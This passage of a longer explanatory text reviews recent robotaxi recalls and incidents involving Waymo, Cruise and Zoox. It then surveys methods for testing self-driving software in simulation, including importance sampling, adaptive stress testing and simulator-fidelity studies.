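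Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the software fix. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A district spokesperson told CBS News of only one citation after the fix, and the counts may differ because the update took 12 days to reach every car. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported totals of 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

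One of the January cases had a different cause. On the morning of the 12th, an empty taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, on a dry road in daylight. It then sent a message to a remote helper in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the taxi drove past. A test of the software alone might have missed this failure. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the taxi did.

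Waymo believes its November update made the taxis better than human drivers in these situations, and the Austin scene makes that more plausible. But the law requires a driver to stop every time, and a low average rate of violations does little to reassure a school district that keeps recording them.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 of the cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, but also the start of a new school year. If the violations have stopped, the cause is probably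 some later change rather than the recall remedy.

### When every car asks for help at once

Remote helpers also contributed to the problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, as IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* recounts, and the company suspended service that evening.

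Waymo said afterwards that its cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote helpers to confirm what they have detected. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and during the power cut the requests arrived faster than the helpers could answer them.

A backlog of requests can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case, four helpers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer eight a minute. At five requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 20 a minute, the queue grows by 12 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Each waiting car also blocks others, even though its software is doing what it did in every successful test at a single traffic light that had lost power.

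The taxis were legally allowed on those streets, and Waymo had prepared them for broken traffic lights. Waymo did not issue a recall over the episode, so the explanation comes from the company rather than from a regulatory filing. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. Public evidence doesn't yet show how well this would work in another large blackout. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks, but not whether the cause was similar.

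### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In its recall filing for 3,791 cars (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that might be impassable. Waymo did not say why, but one guess is that the software tended to avoid stopping on fast roads because a stationary car there is itself a hazard.

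The road was within the permitted operating conditions that day. Waymo's immediate remedy was to narrow those conditions rather than change the driving software. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places where a high-speed road might flood. This is quick, and it works as long as the company can predict where the flooding will be.

A month later, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed this to extreme weather and to taxis driving into flooded areas, so the new limits had apparently not kept every car out of floodwater. Waymo said in its May filing that it was still working on a final remedy.

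### An officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo taxi reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the taxi moved forward and collided with a car that came out from behind an obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account of the filing for recall 26E087. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the same filing, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following a command while the person who gave it was out of sight.

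Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo sent the agency about a crash in Austin that month. This is probably the same crash, but the public copy omits the day. The taxi was moving at 8 mph, nobody reported an injury, and both vehicles needed towing. The other driver had entered the intersection on an officer's instructions. On the form, Waymo answered "Yes" when asked whether the car was within its operational design domain.

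The crash report mentions officers directing traffic, but not that the taxi lost sight of one. An investigator with only that report might have attributed the crash to a misjudged gap between cars. The eventual explanation is closer to that of the Tempe crash, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, though the taxi in Austin lost an officer's command instead. A test in which the officer stayed in view throughout would not have exposed the fault.

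Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company has linked no other collision to the fault. Because there were so few known failures before the update, a month without another is little evidence that the correction works.

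### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. By then, an NHTSA investigation had already covered problems its cars had entering construction zones, according to the Arizona Digital Free Press. The agency closed that case in 2025, citing two recalls, but one concerned a crash into a utility pole and the other barriers such as chains and gates.

The first freeway failures in the filing happened in Phoenix, where one taxi on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures for closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and soon paused it in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

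Those 13 entries happened on only three dates, and 12 of them on just two. As with the F-22s at the date line, the repeats add little evidence about how often the fault will appear. They also mean that several cars can be among construction workers before anyone at the company reacts to the first.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that on a trip in May the taxi drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He saw construction signs and lights, and said the car sped up. The taxi eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

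Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. According to its final filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs hazards against each other, but a simplified planner shows how the two causes could combine.

Suppose the planner gives each possible path a penalty and takes the path with the lowest expected penalty. Staying behind a truck that is braking hard has a penalty of 4. Moving into the next lane has a penalty of 10 if that lane is closed and 0 if it is open. If the software estimates a 30% chance that the lane is closed, moving over has an expected penalty of only 3, so the car drives into the coned-off lane. Better recognition might raise the estimate to 90% and the expected penalty to 9. Engineers could instead double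 the penalty for entering a closed lane, which would raise the expected penalty from 3 to 6. Either change would keep this car in its lane. But a very high penalty could stop a car from avoiding a real hazard because a stray cone made the next lane look closed.

Waymo's remedy included changes to both the cars and its operations. It improved how the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave remote helpers more ways to assist. These cars were permitted to drive on freeways, and any car that uses freeways will come across closed lanes, so staying out of them is part of the task.

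Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix on 29 July. Those dates may refer to public rides.

The filing doesn't describe the tests of the remedy. By the rule of three, a car would have to meet about 15,000 closures, in many different layouts, without entering any of them to show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than one in 5,000.

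The cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) cites the filing for a new recall, which lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Tiền Phong, cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures in the first eight cases. If there were no incidents between the return on 25 June and the end of September, the repaired software ran for about 14 weeks before the problem reappeared.

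On 6 November, Waymo changed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closed lanes. Its cars still entered a work area marked with cones three times on 9 November. Waymo added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, gives slightly different dates from Waymo. It says three Waymo taxis entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. These may be three of the first eight incidents, or the DMV and Waymo may have dated the same event differently.

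The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a taxi came upon a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. The taxi tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cars, and the California Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker.

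The June remedy might not have helped there. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an open road with no cones or signs. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing cars without a driver on any of the state's freeways. It announced the ban six days later, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety and noting that the latest incidents had come after an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).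 The company then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets, though its taxis still use surface streets. It told CBS News that freeway tests would continue with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Eleven days later, it was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim fix.

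The June remedy didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn, when its fleet and service area were larger. However, the two filings may not count exactly the same kinds of event. Without the number of freeway miles and closures in each period, nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether the rate fell.

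### Cruise and Zoox

The most serious of these failures involved Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The collision happened on a city street where Cruise had permission to operate. In its recall filing, which covered 950 cars, the company said its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

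Cruise estimated that, if the fault was not corrected, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven only about 5 million miles. Even at a rate of one such collision per 10 million miles, they would have had about a 60% chance of driving that distance without one, so Cruise could not have relied on its driving record to find the fault.

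Cruise changed the software to keep the car still after a crash of this kind, but the change was never properly tested in driverless service. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the DMV believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

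A much milder incident in San Francisco on 8 May 2025 raised a similar problem. An empty taxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, braked at an intersection to give way to a person on an electric scooter, who ran into it and fell. The taxi then moved off with the rider still on the ground next to it, and finished its turn without touching them again. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles and improved how the vehicles track people very close to them.

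Zoox had recalled its software earlier the same month because of a wrong prediction. In Las Vegas on 8 April, a car approached one of its taxis from the side. The taxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, but its driver stopped to give way, and the taxi hit the car. Zoox issued another recall in December 2025, after finding 62 cases since late August in which its vehicles had crossed the centre line or blocked a crosswalk near an intersection. Each of these situations arises in ordinary city driving.

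### Had anyone tested these situations?

In its filings on school buses, floods and the June freeway recall, Waymo never says that it had failed to test the situation involved. It also doesn't publish a list of its tests, so the public usually has to infer what it tested from what the cars could already do.

| Situation | What the public record shows | Known to be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses after the November 2025 correction | Waymo validated the correction before installing it | Yes, though not in what variety |
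| Dark traffic lights across a whole city | The cars had a procedure for single dark lights | The procedure probably, the rush of requests unclear |
| Deep water on a fast road | The software detected the water and slowed the car | Not shown |
| An officer hidden by traffic | The car obeyed the officer's first signal | Not shown |
| Closed freeway lanes after June 2026 | Waymo had designed a remedy for this problem | Probably, but the tests are not public |
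| A person under the car after a crash | Cruise had a routine for what to do after a collision | Not shown |

The school buses are therefore the clearest example of cars mishandling a situation that their company had tested. None of the six cases clearly involves a situation that nobody had tested, because a company may have tested only part of a category, such as deep water on slow roads or a visible officer at a quiet intersection, and recorded the whole category as covered.

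A crash doesn't always mean that a car performed worse than its tests suggested. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and she suffered minor injuries. A child appearing from behind a parked vehicle is a standard test scenario. Waymo says that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its own model. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, according to Blad. The taxi may have braked very well even if 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour.

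### What the failures have in common

In many of these cases, the car detected what mattered and then did the wrong thing. The taxis stopped for the school buses, registered the floodwater and obeyed the officer's first signal. The rules behind these errors were often sensible: don't block a bus, don't stay in traffic after a crash, ask a person if in doubt. As with Uber's one-second delay in braking, they caused failures when the car followed them in situations where something else should have taken priority. A test that checks only whether the software recognises a bus or a flood will miss this kind of fault.

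In many of the situations, police officers, road crews or school bus drivers can also change what a car is supposed to do, sometimes within seconds. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. According to CarPro, NHTSA insisted in a letter to developers that emergency scenes are part of everyday driving, not rare "edge cases" to sort out later.

Companies often respond first by narrowing the operating conditions, because that is faster than fixing the software. This works well when the boundary is clear, as with a ban on all freeway driving, but less well for floods and lane closures, which can appear where no map or forecast shows them. Waymo's taxis were in flooded streets again a month after the first limits, and in a closed lane three days after the limits of 6 November.

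Few of the incidents ended in a crash, so they barely affect Waymo's overall crash record, which remains far better than that of human drivers. Regulators acted anyway, because a taxi can drive through a construction zone without hitting anyone simply because nobody is in its way.

Waymo presents recalls as a normal part of development. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson who called the two filings of November 2026 "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as it moves into more complex environments. Hogan, too, expects companies to meet such problems and solve them one recall at a time. That description is fair for the crash with the hidden officer, in which one known collision led to one correction, but it is less convincing for the freeway recall. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June for driving into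 construction zones, then put them back on freeways with a remedy that failed.

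## Can simulation supply the situations the road has not shown?

To test whether a repair has worked, a simulator can generate 15,000 freeway lane closures, which no road authority will provide. If each scene takes 25 seconds to compute, one computer will finish in a little over four days, and nobody gets hurt if the simulated car drives into the work zone. The result applies to real freeways only if the simulated closures resemble real ones and the simulated car reacts as the real car would.

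### From a description to a simulated run

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a traffic situation in words, then narrow the description until a computer can run it. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces the method to the German research project PEGASUS, which defined four levels of abstraction for scenarios. The table applies these levels to a test from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020).

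| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on |
| Abstract | The same description in a form a computer can check | One car and one pedestrian, whose paths cross; the pedestrian pauses once |
| Logical | A range for each quantity | The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres, then pauses for 1 to 3 seconds |
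| Concrete | One value for each quantity | 10.54 seconds, 4.50 metres, 2.67 seconds |

A program drew values at random from the three ranges and ran each combination in a simulator, where Baidu's Apollo software drove the car. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. About 2% of the 1,294 runs were unsafe. Most of the unsafe runs had similar values, but some were far from the main cluster, and a tester who picked a few combinations by hand could easily have missed those.

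Random sampling worked because a hesitating pedestrian is already a difficult situation. In ordinary traffic, a good car might crash once in 100,000 trips, so random sampling would use nearly all of the simulator's time on trips where nothing happens.

### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling saves most of that time. Testers make dangerous events much more common in the simulation than on the road, then give each crash less weight to make up for it. Let *P* be the probability of a run's events in real traffic and *q* their probability in the test. For *n* runs:

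crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) × the sum of *P* ÷ *q* over all the runs that ended in a crash

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 trips. A tester puts a dangerous cut-in into half of 1,000 simulated trips and gets about 50 crashes. The tester weights each crash by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. Random driving would need about five million trips to produce 50 crashes.

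The method is much weaker for dangers the tester didn't think of. Suppose the car also crashes on one ordinary trip in 100,000, for some unknown reason, which doubles its true crash rate. The 500 simulated trips without a cut-in have a 99.5% chance of missing this problem, and the estimate will then be half the true rate. If one such crash does occur in the simulation, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to around 100 times the true rate. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions of the whole test, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is too low.

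### Teaching traffic when to be dangerous

In a long simulation, a run's weight is the product of a ratio for each choice by each simulated driver. If the drivers behave oddly all the time, the weights vary enormously and a few runs determine the result. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the traffic natural except at a few selected moments, when one car near the test car may do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

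Through reinforcement learning, a neural network learns when that should happen. It tries actions and adjusts itself according to a score. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because of the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues cut the moments without danger out of the training data and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method dense. In a demonstration where the only aim was to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

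They then measured how many runs it took to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

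(On the tracks, the real car drove among virtual ones, and the figures for natural traffic are calculations.)

On the simulated highway, the car crashed in about one run in 310 in the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million in natural traffic. After reweighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the test. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulations in natural traffic to check this, so the agreement is good evidence that the reweighting works.

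However, the check compares one simulation with another. The researchers use "unbiased" to mean that the fast method gives the same answer on average as their own simulated natural traffic. They also varied only the road layout and the moving objects, two of the six layers in a common description of driving scenes. Weather and temporary changes such as roadworks belong to other layers, so the method as tested would not have found Waymo's trouble with closed lanes.

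### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers who don't need a crash rate can search for failures directly. The difficulty is that a search can nearly always find one, because no car can avoid a driver who swerves into it at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, therefore looks for the most probable failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the things that vary, such as the wind or the other drivers, and tries to maximise a score:

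score = (bonus for a failure, or minus the distance by which it missed one) + the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the failures it finds, the algorithm prefers those made up of likely steps.

Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, and the pilot who had been told to climb then began to do so from below the other aircraft.

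The 18% isn't a failure rate. When other researchers ran a later version of ACAS X through nearly six million encounters drawn at random from the same statistical model, about 0.017% ended in a near collision, 20% fewer than with the older system it was meant to replace. The search also can't show that an encounter is safe. In the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the algorithm may have failed to find one.

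A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one of them fails. This would be a useful addition to regression tests after a software update.

Which crash is most likely depends on the model of how people behave. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested a simple driving program at a crosswalk. They assumed that pedestrians walk straight on average, with small random changes of speed and direction, but they acknowledge that real pedestrians also react to the car. In two of the three scenarios, the search found a crash in which a pedestrian turned towards the car, which did not help the engineers improve the program. In the other, the car was at fault because it ignored people until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only crashes for which the car is responsible,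 and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds formal rules about responsibility to the search.

### Bad data instead of bad traffic

Software can also fail when one of its parts sends abnormal data to another. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of testing for this in 17 systems, including robot arms and unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. The testing tool intercepts messages between the parts of a running system, replaces a value with an abnormal one and passes the message on. It then checks whether the software crashes, freezes or breaks a safety rule, such as a speed limit.

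One robot sped up without limit when its measured speed was "not a number", a special value that computers produce for calculations like zero divided by zero. Testing whether this value is greater than another always gives false, so the software never detected that the robot was above its speed limit. Another vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because its software recorded reverse speeds as negative. Reversing at 10 was recorded as -10, which is below a limit of 5.

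Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 faults from 11 of the projects. A single bad value in one field triggered 42% of them. That resembles the interaction rule from combinatorial testing, but many faults also needed 10 to 14 other fields to have particular values, which normal operation happened to supply. Changing one value in a live message therefore often produced the right combination, which a tester building messages from scratch would seldom have found.

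Of the 112 faults that the researchers could classify by ease of prevention, simple checks on incoming data would have stopped 98. Watching only for crashes and freezes would have missed some faults. In one system with a written safety specification, 64% of the faults broke a safety rule while the software kept running.

### A driving test for driverless cars

Companies run most simulated tests themselves. Waymo, Cruise and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, have published outlines of their methods, but Liu, Wang and colleagues write in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (October 2026) that the details are largely inaccessible to outsiders. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, propose an assessment that an independent body could run without any knowledge of a car's software.

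The assessment has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as following another car or turning left across traffic. Testers grade each case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash, leave out the trivial and impossible ones, and choose more cases from the difficult end. They run each case three times, and the car fails a skill if it collides in any run. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

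Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed six of the 14 skills, including stopping for red lights and for pedestrians at crosswalks. These are the eight it failed:

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
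| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 71% |
| Another car turning left across its path | 56% |
| Another car entering a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of everything around it, so these crashes came from its decisions. Errors in reading camera or lidar data would have caused more. Autoware is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues say it may not match commercial systems like Waymo's.

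They also tested real cars on a track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed five cases with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing. The researchers present the Tesla test only as a demonstration, and ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% even if all ten cases had been equally difficult. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual cars and crashed in much the same ways as in the simulator. These results are older than the publication date suggests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a version from May of that year, already describes the Lincoln's track test.

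A collision in simulation proves that the software can fail in that simulated case, but a pass is weaker evidence. It supports a claim about a whole skill only if a car that handles one case also handles similar ones. Liu and colleagues assume this consistency, and in their worked example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case at zero. But most of the autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues examined lacked it.

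### Does the real car do the same?

Fremont's team compared simulation with reality by repeating seven of their simulated cases on a test track in California. A Lincoln running the same Apollo software turned right while a motorised dummy crossed the road.

| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (3 cases) | 10 | 1 |
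| Clearly safe (2 cases) | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe with the real car, which hit the dummy in one of them. Of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe with the real car. In the other run, the car's centre came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

Simulation worked well here as a way to choose track tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. Six of 23 runs gave an unsafe result, compared with about one in 50 expected if the team had drawn cases at random and the track had matched the simulator. The results are weak proof of safety, however, because one in 15 "safe" runs was a near miss, and even the five runs of clearly safe cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

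Some of the disagreement arose because real runs of the same case differed from each other. In one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. To separate the causes, Fremont and colleagues put the timings measured on the track back into the simulator and reran it. At the worst point, the simulated paths deviated from the real ones by 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds, but from each other by only about 1 to 4. One difference was that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. Their study covers one manoeuvre, with software from 2019, so the percentages don't show how well a modern company's simulator performs.

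Simulators also disagree with one another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco give an example in which the same software drove the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. They tested three lane-keeping systems and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three simulators. When they searched with one simulator, 47% of the failures they found were valid. Searching separately in two simulators and combining the results raised the share to 65%. Their method, which tries each road in two simulators during the search and pursues roads on which the simulators agree, reached 70%.

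More than half of the failures from a single simulator could therefore come from quirks of that simulator. But this estimate uses the third simulator as a substitute for reality, and the tests covered only lane keeping. Simulators that represent a bend in the same way may still share a poor model of how pedestrians behave.

Such models can change the results a great deal. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes simulated pedestrians that reproduce ten known features of how people cross roads, such as adjusting their walk partway across. Under the same conditions, these pedestrians had fewer collisions than CARLA's standard ones. A company that tested with the standard pedestrians might blame its car for crashes that a real person would have avoided. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska,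 2021) argues that before simulated tests can count towards certification, testers must justify treating the simulator as a trustworthy replica.

Newer simulators may close part of this gap. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes look and develop, then generates new scenes. In principle, it could produce a pickup travelling backwards without anyone building that scene by hand. Liu and colleagues suggest adding two Nvidia products, Cosmos and Omniverse, so that their assessment can test cameras and lidar as well as decisions. They also consider world models promising for imitating human drivers over long periods, which they call a significant unsolved problem.

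### Where the frequencies come from

A car's crash rate depends on how often each situation arises (*f*) and the car's chance of crashing in it (*q*). A good simulator can estimate *q* by running a situation thousands of times. However realistic the simulation is, *f* has to come from road data or somebody's judgement.

Suppose Waymo's fleet has met a rare situation five times. A simulator could run 10,000 variations of it and estimate *q* closely. But five encounters are compatible with a true average anywhere between about 1.6 and 11.7, so the situation's share of the crash rate would still be uncertain by a factor of seven. If the situation is missing from the model, the simulator will never produce it, and reweighting the results cannot correct for its absence.

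Liu's team face this problem because even large sets of recorded driving contain few crashes. They make their simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, in line with research on human error, and adjust the frequency of each kind of error until the crashes match police statistics. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is reassuring, but it is partly a result of the adjustment. Police records also show where people crash, whereas a driverless car may fail in situations that people handle too easily to appear in those records, such as following a row of cones out of a closed lane.

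Developers can fix many failures without knowing any of these frequencies. Liu and colleagues reported that Autoware got stuck in one small roundabout when another car edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed the problem, though nobody could have said how often it would happen in a real city. The same goes for the robot with the invalid speed, since a check for "not a number" takes a line or two of code. If anyone had simulated a pickup under tow at an angle before December 2023, one wrong prediction would have been reason enough to correct Waymo's software.

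The frequency of a danger also matters when the fix for it creates new risks. Autoware avoided every car that cut in on it, but by the researchers' measure it was too cautious in 81% of those runs, and needlessly hard braking can cause rear-end crashes. A developer who makes a car brake earlier for some rare danger has to know roughly how rare it is, or the change may cause more crashes than it prevents.

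## How is it decided that testing has been enough?

Developers have to stop testing and put their cars on the road at some point, even though no amount of simulation or driving will have covered everything. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues asked testing experts at nine companies in six countries how they decide when to stop. None described a threshold that would work for every system. They relied on requirements, coverage figures and mileage, and on engineering experience when the numbers were inconclusive. Two said time and resources also affected how much they tested. Nine interviews are a small sample, and seven of the experts came through the researchers' own contacts. But Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

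### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The Tempe crash involved such a hazard, because Uber's software ran as its engineers had written it. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
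|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the scenario | A single traffic light that has lost power | Deep water on a fast road, once a Waymo taxi had driven into it |
| The developer doesn't know it | Oddities that the car happens to handle | A pickup under tow at an angle, before December 2023 |

When developers know of a danger, they change the software or keep the car away from it, then test until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown dangers so that they can work on those too, for example by driving in real traffic, varying simulated scenes and asking experts what could go wrong. ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk meets a target they have set, but not that they have found every danger.

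A software update can also create new unknown dangers, as Waymo's update of August 2025 did around school buses.

Nobody can measure the unknown dangers directly. In the earlier Good–Turing example, a test fleet's next encounter had a 0.4% chance of being a new type. Testers could estimate how many new types are dangerous from how the car handled the 40 types it had met exactly once. If it mishandled two of them, the share of new types that are dangerous could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. At one encounter every 30 seconds and 25 miles an hour, the car would then meet an unknown danger once every 300 to 8,500 miles. The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed knew of no established method for telling when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

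### Arguing that a car is safe enough

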